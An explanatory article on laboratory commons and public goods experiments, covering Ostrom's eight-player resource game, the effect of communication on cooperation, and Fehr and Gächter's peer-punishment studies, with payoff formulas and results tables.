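# Communication, punishment and cooperation in laboratory commons games

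## What is a commons dilemma, and how is one built in a laboratory?

A commons dilemma is a situation in which several people share something valuable and each gains by taking more of it, or by paying less towards it, but all of them lose if everyone does so. Such dilemmas arise among fishing crews who work the same waters, farmers who pump from the same groundwater, and neighbours who all want a flood wall but would prefer that somebody else paid for it. Economists, political scientists and psychologists study these situations by putting small groups of volunteers into simplified versions of them, with real money at stake, and changing one feature at a time. Much of this research examines what happens when group members can talk to each other or pay to punish one another. To measure the effect of either, researchers need a baseline of how people behave when they can do neither.

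### Taking from a stock and paying into a project

A common-pool resource is a shared stock that is hard to keep people from using, and what one user takes leaves less for others. This definition closely follows *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992), which lists fisheries, forests, grazing ranges, irrigation systems and groundwater basins as examples. *The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, 2002) adds the global atmosphere, into which anyone can release greenhouse gases.

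It is just as hard to keep people from using a public good, but one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else. A weather forecast, for example, is as useful to the thousandth listener as to the first. The difficulty is getting people to pay for the good.

Free-riding means benefiting from others' restraint or contributions without matching them. In a fishery, the free-rider is the crew that keeps fishing while the others hold back; with a flood wall, it is the household that gives nothing. Doing nothing is therefore cooperation in the fishery, since the fish stay in the water, but free-riding in the case of the wall. The benefits are also shared differently, since the heaviest user of a fishery takes home the largest share of the catch, while a flood wall protects every household behind it equally. Researchers can make the payoffs the same while keeping the difference between taking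 and contributing. Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011), in *Bosses and Kings*, paired a public goods game with a common-pool game that offered the same payoffs but differed in whether the players' funds began in private hands or in a common pot.

Commons experiments test a hypothesis that is older than they are. In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin argued that the users of an open commons will ruin it, which he called the tragedy of the commons. Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, traces the economic version of the argument to studies of open fisheries in the 1950s. Those models assume that the resource yields a predictable supply, that its users are alike and fully informed, and that each wants only short-term profit. They also assume that users act independently, never talk, and don't try to change the rules. In these models, each fisher counts his own costs and revenue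 but ignores how his catch affects everyone else's, so together they fish until no profit is left.

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel memorial prize in economics for her work on the commons, thought this last assumption was wrong. Many real fisheries and irrigation systems have users who make and enforce their own rules. But a working irrigation system differs from a failed one in many ways at once, and field observation alone can rarely show which of them mattered. In a laboratory, researchers can start with the theory's own conditions, check whether people overuse the resource under them, and then allow talk or punishment while keeping everything else the same.

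### A resource for eight players

Ostrom and her colleagues Roy Gardner and James Walker took the mathematics of their laboratory commons from the fishery model that the economist H. Scott Gordon published in 1954. Eight people play. At the start of each round everyone receives the same number of tokens, 10 in some sessions and 25 in others, and splits them between two uses. A token in the outside option returns a fixed 5 cents whatever anyone else does, much as an hour of wage labour would. The other tokens go into the shared resource, whose return depends on X, the number of tokens that the whole group has put there:

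total return from the resource = 23X − 0.25X²

The players divide this return in proportion to the tokens each put in, so every token in the resource earns 23 − 0.25X cents. EconPort's *Investment Game*, a page in an online handbook of experimental economics, gives these values in cents, and *Endowment Inequality in Common Pool Resource Games* (2026), a study from the University of Puget Sound that reran the game, took over the same parameters from the original. A player who holds e tokens and puts x of them into the resource therefore earns:

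earnings = 5 × (e − x) + x × (23 − 0.25X)

The negative term creates the dilemma. Each token anyone adds lowers the return on every other token in the resource by a quarter of a cent, and most of those tokens belong to other people.

Each token put into the resource would have earned 5 cents in the outside option, so the group's gain from using the resource is 23X − 0.25X² − 5X, or 18X − 0.25X². This gain peaks at 324 cents a round, when the group puts in 36 tokens, an average of four and a half per person. Net yield is the group's gain from the resource as a share of that maximum.

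| Tokens in the resource | Return per token (cents) | Group's gain (cents) | Net yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 (best for the group) | 14 | 324 | 100% |
| 64 (equilibrium) | 7 | 128 | 39.5% |
| 72 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 80 (everything, with 10 tokens each) | 3 | −160 | −49% |

Now suppose the group is holding at a total of 36 tokens and one player adds another. Her earnings rise by about 7.6 cents, while the other seven players lose about 7.9 cents between them. Each player has the same private incentive to add a token.

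The temptation is greater for a player with more tokens. If everyone else keeps putting in 4.5 tokens, a player with 10 does best to put in all of them, which raises her gain from 40.5 cents to about 76. A player with 25 does best to put in about 20, which raises her gain to about 102 cents and lowers each other player's from 40.5 to 23.

If all eight reason this way, the total climbs until no player can earn more by changing only their own choice. Such a set of choices is called a Nash equilibrium. Under the earnings formula, a player's best choice is 36 minus half of whatever the other seven have put in. If all eight choose the same number x, then x = 36 − 3.5x, which gives x = 8 and a group total of 64. At that total, each token in the resource earns 7 cents, and a player who moves from 8 tokens to either 7 or 9 loses a quarter of a cent. The group gains 128 cents out of a possible 324,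 which is the 39 percent of the optimum that Ostrom reports. The prediction is the same whether players hold 10 tokens or 25, because the calculation does not depend on how many they hold.

The equilibrium total rises with the number of users. For n players and a resource of the same size, it is 72 × n/(n + 1). A single owner would put in 36 tokens and get the largest possible gain. Two players would put in 48 between them and still get 89% of that gain. As the number of players grows without limit, the total approaches 72, where a token earns no more in the resource than outside it, so there is no gain. Hardin's unrestricted commons corresponds to that limit, and the eight-player game is a milder case.

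By this reasoning, talking should make no difference. Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for communication that costs nothing and creates no enforceable promise. A player who has promised to put in four tokens still earns more by putting in eight, and knows that the same is true of every other player. This prediction follows strictly from the assumptions, but groups that could talk did much better than predicted.

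### What groups do with the resource when they cannot talk or punish

Groups overuse the shared resource. Ostrom gives an average net yield of 34% in the games with 10 tokens and 21% in those with 25. Walker's lecture slides, *Common-Pool Resources*, break down results from the same line of experiments by stage. Groups with 10 tokens each had a net yield of 47% in the first ten rounds and 35% in rounds 11 to 25. Groups with 25 tokens each began at −22%, meaning that they would have earned more by leaving the resource alone, and recovered to 21% in the later rounds. Ostrom's baselines are thus very close to the figures for the later rounds, which people played after ten rounds of practice.

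Net yield also falls steeply in this region. A steady total of 68 tokens would produce a yield of 21%, against 39% for a total of 64, so a group with a 21% yield may be putting in close to the equilibrium number of tokens. But totals were not steady. EconPort describes a pulsing pattern in a version of the game with 25 tokens, in which use started high, returns turned negative, players cut back until the resource paid well again, and then they increased their use. The swings became smaller over time but did not settle. In questionnaires afterwards, players said the simplest rule they followed was to put in more when the resource had paid better per token than the outside option and less when it had paid worse. This rule is natural, but a group that follows it stops adjusting only when the two returns are equal, at 72 tokens, where the group earns no more than it would from the outside option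 alone.

The pessimistic theory's equilibrium was the best available predictor of the average outcome in the 10-token games, but it predicted individual behaviour badly. According to Ostrom, in many of the experiments not one player chose the equilibrium strategy, even where the group average came close to it. The number of tokens each player held also mattered, although the theory predicts that it should make no difference. Ostrom compares the 10-token game to farmers cutting a forest with handsaws and the 25-token game to the same farmers with chainsaws. These results are good evidence that unorganised groups overuse a commons, but much weaker evidence that their members are the calculating profit-seekers the model assumes.

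The 2026 rerun, with 64 undergraduates in fixed groups of eight, produced broadly similar results. Over twenty rounds, group totals moved unevenly towards the equilibrium total of 64 tokens, but the difference from it remained statistically significant. Players put in more when everyone held 25 tokens than when everyone held 10. In another treatment, half of each group held 10 tokens and half held 25. The richer players put in more than the equilibrium level of 8 each, and the poorer players put in less. *Endowment Inequality in Common Pool Resource Games* offers a sense of entitlement or a wish to stay ahead of the others as possible explanations, but the experiment could not distinguish between them.

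### The public goods game

For the problem of paying in, researchers use a public goods game, in which members pay into a shared project that benefits everyone, whether or not they paid. The version that the economists Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used has groups of four. Each player receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into the project and how many to keep:

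payoff = y − g + a × (sum of contributions)

Here y is the 20 tokens, g is the player's own contribution, and a is the 0.4 that each group member gets back for every token anyone contributes.

A player who contributes one token gets 0.4 back, a loss of 0.6. The other three players also get 0.4 each, so the group receives 1.6 in total. If nobody contributes, everyone finishes the round with 20 tokens. If everyone contributes everything, the project holds 80 tokens and each player receives 0.4 × 80 = 32. But a player who keeps all 20 tokens while the other three contribute all of theirs finishes with 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44, and the three contributors finish with 24 each. A player who contributes all 20 tokens while the other three contribute nothing does worst, finishing with 8.

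The same conflict arises in a group of size n whenever a is less than 1 and n × a is more than 1. The first condition makes each contribution a loss for the contributor, and the second makes it a gain for the group.

The selfish choice is easier to work out in the public goods game than in the resource game. In the resource game, a player has to guess what the others will do, because the best number of tokens goes down as theirs goes up. In the public goods game, a player loses 0.6 on each token contributed, whatever the others do. Contributing nothing is therefore what economists call a dominant strategy, the best choice against anything the others might do, and the only Nash equilibrium is for all four players to contribute nothing. Selfish players also contribute nothing when the game is repeated a known number of times. In the last round they have no future cooperation to protect, so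 they give nothing. They then have no reason to build goodwill in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### Partners, strangers and real money

Most of these experiments run over many rounds, which makes it hard to tell whether people cooperate because they care about the others in their group or because they want those others to cooperate later. To separate these motives, Fehr and Gächter ran the game in two ways. In a partner design, the same four people stay together for all ten rounds. In a stranger design, the computer reshuffles the participants, normally 24 of them, into new groups of four before each round. The chance of being grouped with the same three people in the next round is then about 1 in 1,800. The chance of meeting at least one of them again is roughly one in three, but the players can't tell when this happens. As a further check, Fehr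 and Gächter ran some sessions in which no two people ever met twice.

Anonymity is an important part of the design. Players sit at computers and don't learn who else is in their group. In the baseline resource game, they saw only the group's total after each round, so they could tell that somebody had taken a lot but not who. In the partner sessions with punishment, Fehr and Gächter showed players each individual contribution but shuffled the order on the screen every round, so that nobody could follow one person's record and hold a past decision against them. They also kept the wording neutral, telling players about a "project" and about assigning "points" without mentioning cheating or punishment.

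The resource experiments were less strict on this point. Ostrom and her colleagues kept the same eight people together, and Fehr and Gächter note that in the 1992 experiments with punishment the players did not know how many rounds were left and could build up individual reputations. Taking less from the resource might therefore have raised even a selfish player's later earnings. This strengthens the baseline evidence for the theory, because groups without talk or punishment overused the resource even though they would keep playing together. But cooperation in a fixed group is harder to interpret, because players might be cooperating for later gain.

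Players are paid real money so that restraint costs them something. In the resource experiments that Ostrom describes, people earned $15 to $25 for a session of an hour to an hour and a half, and were paid in private. The Puget Sound study paid for one randomly chosen round in each treatment, so that early winnings would not make players careless later. These sums are modest, but they depend directly on the players' choices, whereas answers to a questionnaire do not affect what a person earns.

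### What happens to contributions when groups cannot talk or punish

Players in public goods games contribute more than the predicted zero from the start. Ledyard (1993) illustrates this in *Public Goods*, a survey of the early experiments, with four students who have $5 each. Each student puts any amount into an envelope, and the experimenter doubles the total and splits it equally among them. A selfish player would give nothing, and a group of perfect cooperators would give $20. Real groups generally give between $8 and $12, or 40 to 60% of that maximum, with individual contributions ranging from nothing to the full $5.

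Contributions tend to fall when the game is repeated. Ledyard cites one experiment in which they fell from 50% of the group's optimum to 9%, and another in which they fell from 68% to 8%, though in the second the experimenters had tried to make five players believe they were in a group of a hundred. In Fehr and Gächter's sessions without punishment, between 53 and 75% of participants contributed nothing in the final round, and the rest contributed little. In the 25-token resource groups, by contrast, outcomes started far worse than the equilibrium and improved towards it. Fifteen years after Ledyard's survey, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) still called the decline in contributions a lingering puzzle in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*.

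Contributions do not always decline, and the exceptions occur when each token returns more to its contributor. Ledyard reproduces the round-by-round results of a 1984 experiment by Mark Isaac, James Walker and Susan Thomas, in which groups played ten rounds. The average contribution over all groups fell from 51% to 37%. Contributions fell from 43% to 17% when each token returned 0.3 to its contributor, but only from 60% to 57% when it returned 0.75, even though keeping everything was still the dominant strategy. Fehr and Gächter used a return of 0.4, near the lower of these values, which makes their game a hard test of anything meant to keep contributions up.

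## Can talk alone sustain cooperation?

Groups that can talk cooperate far more in commons games than groups that cannot, even when nobody can enforce their agreements. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner showed this by letting the eight players in their resource game meet face to face. Each player then decided alone and anonymously how many tokens to put into the resource, and the experimenters did not enforce any agreements. Players used the meetings to work out how many tokens in total would earn the group the most and how to divide that number among themselves.

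Ostrom reports that a single discussion raised the average net yield from 21% to 55% in groups whose members had 25 tokens each. Groups that met before every round reached 73%. They defected from their agreements 13% of the time, compared with 25% for groups that met once. When members had 10 tokens each, groups that met before every round reached 99%, compared with 34% for groups that did not talk.

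These averages come from few groups. Buckley, Mestelman and colleagues (2014), in *Appropriation from a Common Pool Resource*, went back to the original data and found four groups with 10 tokens each and six with 25 that had played ten silent rounds followed by fifteen with repeated talk. The groups with 10 tokens went from a yield of 28% in their last five silent rounds to 97% in their first five with talk, and all four earned the maximum in the final five. The groups with 25 tokens went from −12% to 71%, then rose to 79% before falling to 62%. By then, some of these groups were doing much better than others.

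These players could talk for free, whereas fishers or farmers have to find the time to meet and somebody has to organise it. Ostrom and her colleagues therefore ran sessions in which a group could talk only after its members had voluntarily raised a fixed sum. This makes the meeting a public good, since each player would prefer the others to pay for it. The groups still averaged about 80% of the optimum, against 34% without talk. In *Communication in a Commons*, an early report on three such groups, Ostrom and Walker (1989) describe the fee as a real barrier that left groups less able to form a joint plan or deal with members who had broken one. All three still managed to meet to some degree and earned significantly more as a result. In *The effect of constrained communication and limited information*, Janssen, Tyson and Lee made players give up harvesting time to communicate, and talk still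 improved the groups' performance.

### Why talk did less for players with 25 tokens

A cheat with 25 tokens can gain more from the resource than one with 10, about 102 cents a round compared with 76, but the larger difference is in the harm to everyone else. Each token in the resource earns 18 − 0.25X cents more than it would outside, where X is the total number of tokens the group puts in. If one player puts in 20 tokens, roughly her most profitable choice, and the others put in 4.5 each, X rises from 36 to 51.5 and this premium falls from 9 cents to about 5. A second cheat lowers it to 1.25 cents, and a third makes it negative. The table gives the same calculation for groups in which everyone except the cheats puts in 4.5 tokens.

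| Number of cheats | Net yield if each cheat puts in 10 tokens | Net yield if each cheat puts in 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 98% | 81% |
| 2 | 91% | 26% |
| 3 | 79% | −67% |

A group whose members each hold 10 tokens can therefore survive a few dishonest members. When members each hold 25 tokens, two dishonest members are enough to destroy most of the gain. Each of the two then earns 25 cents from the resource, less than if both had kept their word. Ostrom, Gardner and Walker called the 25-token game more fragile for this reason.

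The honest members can also respond to cheating by putting in fewer tokens themselves, which works much better when cheats have few tokens. Buckley and colleagues calculated what happens if some players form a coalition and choose their total knowing that the outsiders will do whatever earns them the most. With 10 tokens each, six players can put in a total of 24 while the other two put in all 20 of theirs, and the group still gets 95% of the maximum gain. With 25 tokens each, the corresponding arrangement yields only 48%.

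The observed defection rates fit this picture fairly well. If the rates count individual decisions, 13% in a group of eight is about one broken agreement a round. One defector putting in 20 tokens would reduce the yield to 81%, and groups that talked before every round averaged 73%. A rate of 25% is about two broken agreements a round, which would reduce the yield to 26% if both defectors put in as many tokens as was profitable for them. Groups with a single discussion averaged 55%, so players who broke agreements probably put in far fewer tokens than they could have.

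### What a conversation changes

A conversation might help simply because someone in the group works out the best plan and explains it to the rest. In a 1995 study that Ostrom describes, Moir tested this by telling players in a resource game which joint strategy would earn the group the most. Their use of the resource changed only in the round right after the announcement. An earlier public goods experiment by Isaac, McCue and Plott also found that such information did not reduce free-riding. Knowing the best plan is of little use to a player who expects the others to ignore it.

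Hoenow and Pourviseh (2024), in *Intragroup communication in social dilemmas*, reached the same conclusion with 216 villagers in northern Namibia. Of the 72 people who had discussed a public goods game with their group, 65 correctly answered both of two questions about its rules, compared with 51 of the 72 who had not talked at all. Discussion improved understanding, but that did not explain the higher contributions in groups that talked. This is unsurprising, since people who understand the game better also see more clearly that they earn more by keeping their money.

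Promises are a more likely explanation. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) separated them from other effects of meeting face to face. Students in Amsterdam played a prisoner's dilemma, a two-person game with the same conflict between private and joint gain. If both cooperated, each received 8; if neither did, each received 4. If only one cooperated, that player received nothing and the other received 12. Each pair played only once, which ruled out cooperating for later gain.

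He and his co-authors varied what happened before the players chose. In the baseline, partners met only after choosing, and 21% of players cooperated. When partners first sat together in silence for ten seconds, 24% did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When pairs talked for two minutes but could not say anything that might turn out to be a lie, which ruled out promises, 43% cooperated. When they could say whatever they liked for two minutes, 77% did.

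Most players with this freedom promised to cooperate. Of the 61 who did, 54 kept their promise, while 3 of the 13 who made no promise cooperated. This gap does not prove that promising changed anyone's behaviour, because people who already intend to cooperate may be more likely to promise. The rise in cooperation from 43% to 77% is better evidence, since the experimenters decided which pairs could make promises.

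A promise may bind the person who makes it, if that person dislikes lying, and it may persuade the listener that cooperating is safe. The second effect depends on conditional cooperation, meaning that people cooperate to the extent that they expect or see others do so. To separate the two effects, He and colleagues asked players how likely they thought their partner was to cooperate. They then used the players who could not make promises to estimate how often people with a given expectation cooperate. They applied this relationship to the expectations of players who could talk freely and predicted a cooperation rate of 62.4%. The actual rate was 14.6 percentage points higher, which they attribute to the binding force of promises. This difference is 26% of the total 56-point rise in cooperation. They attribute the other 74% to "type recognition", players' judgements about whether their partner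 was the cooperative sort.

Much of the 74% also depends on promises, because players judge a partner partly by the promises they hear. Of the 56 points, 34 appeared only when players were free to make promises. The split also assumes that expectations cause choices, but players reported their expectations after choosing and were not paid for accuracy. Some who had decided to defect may have judged their partner pessimistically to justify it. Still, the expectations were not just excuses, because they were more accurate after free conversation. On a scale of 0 to 100, players who had talked freely rated partners who cooperated about 37 points more likely to do so than partners who did not. After a silent meeting, the difference was about 2 points.

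Talking might also make people care more about each other as members of the same group, whatever they talk about. Dawes and colleagues (1977) and Bouas and Komorita (1996) found that groups which discussed an unrelated topic cooperated no more than silent ones, while Kurzban (2001) found that they cooperated more. In most such experiments the players already knew about the game and had to avoid mentioning it, which may have made the conversation awkward. Hoenow and Pourviseh avoided this problem by asking some of the Namibian groups to discuss farming before telling them about the game.

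The villagers played once in groups of four. Each received 10 coins, and the experimenters doubled whatever the group contributed and divided it equally. Average contributions were 3.31 coins without talk, 4.14 after the conversation about farming and 5.46 after a discussion of the game itself. The farming conversation could not have included a plan or promise about the game, yet it raised contributions about two-fifths as much as discussing the game did. Both kinds of talk mainly helped groups whose members were not already friends or relatives, which suggests that conversation partly substitutes for the closeness that other groups already have.

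The Amsterdam students became much more optimistic about their partners after talking freely, whereas the Namibian villagers' expectations of one another hardly changed, even though their contributions rose. The villagers may have had less to learn, since they described only 15 of their 645 relationships with other group members as being with strangers. Hoenow and Pourviseh suggest that discussion raised contributions by making people feel that they ought to keep their commitments. Bicchieri (2002), in *Covenants without Swords*, had likewise argued that talk works more by activating social norms than by strengthening group identity. But nobody listened to the villagers' discussions or asked whether they had made promises, so the commitment explanation remains an inference.

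When groups meet repeatedly, members can also scold each other. Ostrom's players did not know who had broken an agreement, so they criticised the offenders in front of the whole group. This may partly explain why repeated meetings did better than a single discussion in the 25-token game, though meeting again also let players renew their promises and adjust the plan. Scolding isn't always necessary, since in some public goods games a single conversation before the first round has kept contributions high almost to the end.

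### Meeting in person, chatting and exchanging numbers

Bochet, Page and Putterman (2002), in *Communication and Punishment in Voluntary Contribution Experiments*, found this with groups of four students at Brown University. Each student received 10 experimental dollars a round for ten rounds, and each dollar contributed returned 0.4 dollars to every member, the same low return that Fehr and Gächter used. Some groups talked face to face for five minutes before the first round. Others used an anonymous online chat room before rounds 1, 4 and 7. A third set could only exchange numbers. Before every round, members of these groups typed in possible contributions, saw one another's entries and revised their own as often as they liked until time ran out. The rules banned threats and offers of payment in the spoken and written conversations.

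| Form of communication | Average contribution (out of 10) | Contribution in the last round | Average earnings per round (out of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75 | 1.94 | 12.85 |
| Numbers only | 4.68 | 1.95 | 12.89 |
| Chat room | 8.14 | 5.21 | 14.88 |
| Face to face | 9.62 | 7.81 | 15.77 |

The groups that met in person gave almost everything for nine rounds without speaking again. Even in the tenth round, which everyone knew was the last, 25 of the 32 players contributed their full 10 dollars. Since they could gain nothing later from contributing, this is strong evidence that many people will keep an agreement for its own sake. The other seven gave nothing, so some of the earlier cooperation was probably calculated.

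Contributions in the chat groups fell between chats and recovered after the next one. They averaged 9.33 dollars after the first chat, dropped to 7.75 by the third round, and returned to 9.42 after the second chat. The pattern repeated with the third chat. The effect of a written agreement seems to have faded within a few rounds unless players renewed it. About a quarter of the substantive messages discussed the best strategy, and most of the rest expressed commitment or encouragement.

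Letting players send only numbers had almost no effect, although typing "10" would seem to announce the same intention as saying "I'll put in 10." Other experiments that let players signal only their intended contributions also found no benefit, and in one of them contributions fell. Players who can send only numbers can't explain a plan, accept someone else's or give their word. The lack of effect is further evidence that talk does more than show which choice is best for the group, since a screen full of tens would show that too.

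*Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a more recent study of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, gives some indication of which words matter by comparing players' messages with the choices they made immediately afterwards. When two humans played each other, they cooperated 87% of the time after proposing cooperation and about 80% of the time after other messages, a difference that could easily be chance. Players cooperated after all 28 messages that stated a rule for how to play, but 28 is too few to show that stating a rule made the difference.

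Across the wider literature, talk has a large effect on cooperation. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010), a meta-analysis that combined 45 estimates, found that cooperation was on average about one standard deviation higher with communication than without it (d = 1.01). The standard deviation measures how widely individual results are spread. If cooperation followed a bell curve, the average participant who could talk would cooperate more than about 84% of those who could not. That figure would be 89% for face-to-face discussion (d = 1.21) and 68% for written messages (d = 0.46). An estimate by He and co-authors, which draws on David Sally's 1995 review of 37 experiments, is that meeting and talking raises cooperation by an average of 40 percentage points.

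The disadvantage of writing may have shrunk since many of those studies. In 1996 Rocco and Warglien tried electronic messages in Ostrom's resource game and found them far less effective than meeting in person, partly because players typed over one another instead of reading and replying. Abatayo, Lynham and Sherstyuk (2015), in *Facebook-to-Facebook*, later gave groups of four American students ten minutes to talk in person, in a Facebook group or by anonymous text chat. All three worked about equally well in a public goods game. The researchers attribute this to young adults having learned to build trust by texting all day. Since all the participants were students with Facebook accounts, the result may not hold for people less used to writing to each other.

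Talk also works with other payoffs. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, used a public goods game in which the return changes with the amount contributed, as in the resource game. Non-binding agreements increased cooperation significantly more than peer punishment did. In a much larger experiment, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions and 7,100 participants. The best predictor of whether punishment would help or harm a group was whether its members could communicate.

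### Where talk is weaker

The size of the temptation does not explain every failure. Buckley and colleagues compared Ostrom's groups with their own groups of twelve, whose members each held 28 tokens and could use a chat room before every round. The best total for this resource was 156 tokens, or 13 per person. Net yield fell from 65% in the first five rounds to 46% in the next five and 39% in the last five. By then it was no longer statistically distinguishable from the equilibrium prediction of 28%.

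A single act of cheating should have done about as little harm to the group in this game as in Ostrom's 10-token game. If one player put in all 28 tokens while the others kept to 13, she would nearly double her own gain, but the group would lose less than 1% of its total. Yet agreements that lasted in the 10-token game gradually broke down in this one. The larger groups and the use of chat may be reasons, but Buckley and his co-authors suggest another. Their players had 29 possible choices instead of 11, and a small change in a player's choice barely affected her earnings, so a group could drift away from its agreement a token or two at a time. To test this, they proposed giving Ostrom's players finer choices and their own players coarser ones.

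Balliet found that communication had a stronger effect in larger groups than in smaller ones, so group size alone doesn't explain the failure either. But most of the evidence comes from groups small enough for everyone to hear everyone else, so we can infer little from it about whether hundreds of users could reach an agreement.

Inequality makes it harder to decide what to agree on. When everyone holds the same number of tokens, equal shares are the obvious rule. In a resource experiment that Hackett and colleagues published in 1994, four players held 8 tokens each, four held 24, and the group would earn the most by putting in 56 in total. The players could each put in 7, or they could divide the total in proportion to their holdings, with the poorer players putting in 3.5 and the richer ones 10.5. Both rules give the group the same total gain, but the second gives a richer player three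 times as much of it as a poorer one. Knowing the group's best total doesn't settle which rule is fairer. Ostrom limited her laboratory conclusion to small groups of similar users with complete information about the game, and treated differences between users as an unresolved puzzle.

Talk is also less likely to sustain cooperation among people who will not deal with each other again. According to *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025), the benefits of talk tend to persist when the same people keep playing together. In the study's simulations, successful strategies spread through a population. Non-binding communication could not sustain cooperation when anyone could meet anyone else in a single anonymous encounter, but it could when the population's structure limited who met whom. The students in Amsterdam kept most of their promises in a game they played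 only once. This shows how people treat a stranger they have just met and talked to, but not whether they would keep trusting strangers after several had lied to them.

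## Will people pay to punish free-riders, and does it raise contributions?

A group that can only talk can do little more than scold a member who breaks an agreement. Groups outside the laboratory often go further against people who let them down. Fehr and Gächter cite the British miners' strike of 1984, when people in mining communities boycotted shops and cinemas to isolate supporters of the "scab union", and expelled them from football teams, bands and choirs. Shunning a neighbour is hard on the person who does it, but every striker benefits if the strike holds. Researchers reproduce this situation with peer punishment, in which a player can pay a fee to reduce another group member's earnings.

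Two earlier experiments had already let players pay for sanctions. *An individualistic approach to institution formation* (2014) describes a 1986 public goods game in which Toshio Yamagishi let players voluntarily fund a shared sanctioning institution, though they couldn't choose individually whom to punish. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner then let members of their resource groups punish each other individually. But those groups stayed together for an unknown number of rounds, so a player might have punished a heavy user just to have more of the resource left later. Selfish people can have good reasons to punish in a long relationship, and the economists David Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen had shown in 1989 that purely selfish players could keep cooperating until the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma if they could ostracise defectors.

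Fehr and Gächter wanted to know whether people would punish free-riders when they had nothing to gain from it. They ran an experiment with 112 students at the University of Zurich in early 1996 and published it in full in 2000. They excluded economics students and recruited participants by letters to their homes, to make it less likely that they knew each other.

### How players could punish each other

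The students played the four-person game described earlier, in which each player has 20 tokens and every token contributed returns 0.4 to each member. In the rounds with punishment, players then saw what each of the other three had contributed and could assign each of them up to ten punishment points. Each point took away 10% of what the punished player had earned in the first stage, until nothing was left. The first two points assigned to a person cost the punisher 1 token each, and further points cost more, for a total of 9 tokens for five points and 30 for ten.

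Suppose three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing. The free-rider earns 44 tokens, compared with the 32 he would have earned by contributing everything too. If each of the others assigns him one punishment point, he loses 30% of his earnings and finishes with 30.8, less than if everyone had contributed. The three punishers each spend 1 token and finish with 23 instead of 24.

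One player could achieve the same result alone by assigning three points at a cost of 4 tokens, so each of the three contributors would prefer the other two to do the punishing. Punishment is itself a public good, as Alsobay and colleagues point out, because everyone gains when free-riders are deterred but nobody has a selfish reason to pay for it.

Every student played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some had punishment first and others had it second, and they learned about the second part only after finishing the first. The groups changed every round in three sessions (72 students in total) and stayed the same in the other two (40 students in ten groups). Even in the fixed groups, players could not track one another from round to round. They learned how many punishment points they had received in total, but not who had assigned them or how many the others had received.

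### Why selfish players would neither punish nor contribute

The standard prediction comes from backward induction, which means reasoning from the last round back to the first. The same reasoning predicts zero contributions without punishment. When players can punish, the last decision is whether to punish someone in round ten. The punished player has no rounds left in which to contribute more, so the punisher would gain nothing for the tokens spent, and a selfish player spends none.

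When players decide what to contribute in round ten, they can foresee that nobody will punish them. Each token they contribute still costs them 0.6, so nobody contributes.

Punishing someone in round nine therefore can't increase cooperation in round ten, so the threat of punishment isn't credible in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. For the groups that changed each round, the argument is shorter, because a player who punishes someone is unlikely to be in a group with that person again soon.

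Theory predicts that no one will contribute, with or without punishment, whether groups are fixed or changing. But this prediction assumes that every player is selfish and that everyone knows it. If a selfish player suspects that some others will punish him even at a loss to themselves, he has a selfish reason to contribute.

### What the Zurich students did

Contributions were far higher when players could punish.

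| Average contribution (out of 20 tokens) | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Changing groups, all ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Changing groups, final round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups, all ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, final round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Contributions without punishment were also low in earlier experiments. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of 12 public goods experiments in which 73% of 1,042 participants gave nothing in the final round.

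All ten fixed groups contributed more with punishment than without it. In the final round with punishment, 82.5% of their members gave all 20 tokens, although nobody could gain by punishing them at that point. In one group, all four members gave nothing in the final round without punishment and everything in the final round with it. Two groups contributed much less, averaging 13.5 and 10.5 tokens at the end.

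In the changing groups, contributions stayed well above the baseline but never settled at a common level. The most common contribution in the final round was 15 tokens, which only 14% of players chose.

In the session where changing groups played first without punishment, contributions had fallen to about 2 tokens by round ten. They jumped in round eleven, when punishment became possible, and reached 13 by round twenty. Players chose their contributions for round eleven before anyone had been punished, so they must have been responding to the prospect of punishment.

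The announcement of a new experiment might also have prompted these students to make a fresh start, but a fresh start can't explain both a rise and a fall in contributions. The students who began with punishment got the same announcement, and their contributions fell at once when punishment was no longer possible. In the changing groups, contributions dropped from about 12 tokens to slightly below 2 over eight rounds.

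Players saw each person's contribution in the rounds with punishment, but only the group's total in the rounds without it. Some may therefore have given more because the others could see what they gave, rather than because they could be punished.

### Whom players punished, and how those players responded

Players punished people who gave less than the rest of the group, and did so more heavily the larger the shortfall. A member of a fixed group who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, enough to remove about two-thirds of that round's earnings. Players who gave more than the average received far fewer points, though some were punished.

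Fehr and Gächter estimated that each token of shortfall brought an extra 0.42 punishment points in fixed groups and 0.24 in changing groups. This difference helps to explain why only the fixed groups approached full cooperation. A player gains 0.6 tokens by holding one back. For someone contributing the average amount, the extra punishment would take away roughly 1.3 tokens in a fixed group, well above the gain, but only about 0.65 in a changing group, which is close to the gain.

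Fixed groups also settled on a standard more easily. In these groups, 57% of contributions were within 2 tokens of the other members' average, compared with 26% in the changing groups. Punishment in fixed groups depended on the gap between a player's contribution and the others', not on how much the others gave. In the changing groups, the same gap drew more punishment when the others' contributions were low. Fehr and Gächter took this as a sign that some players there were still trying to raise the standard.

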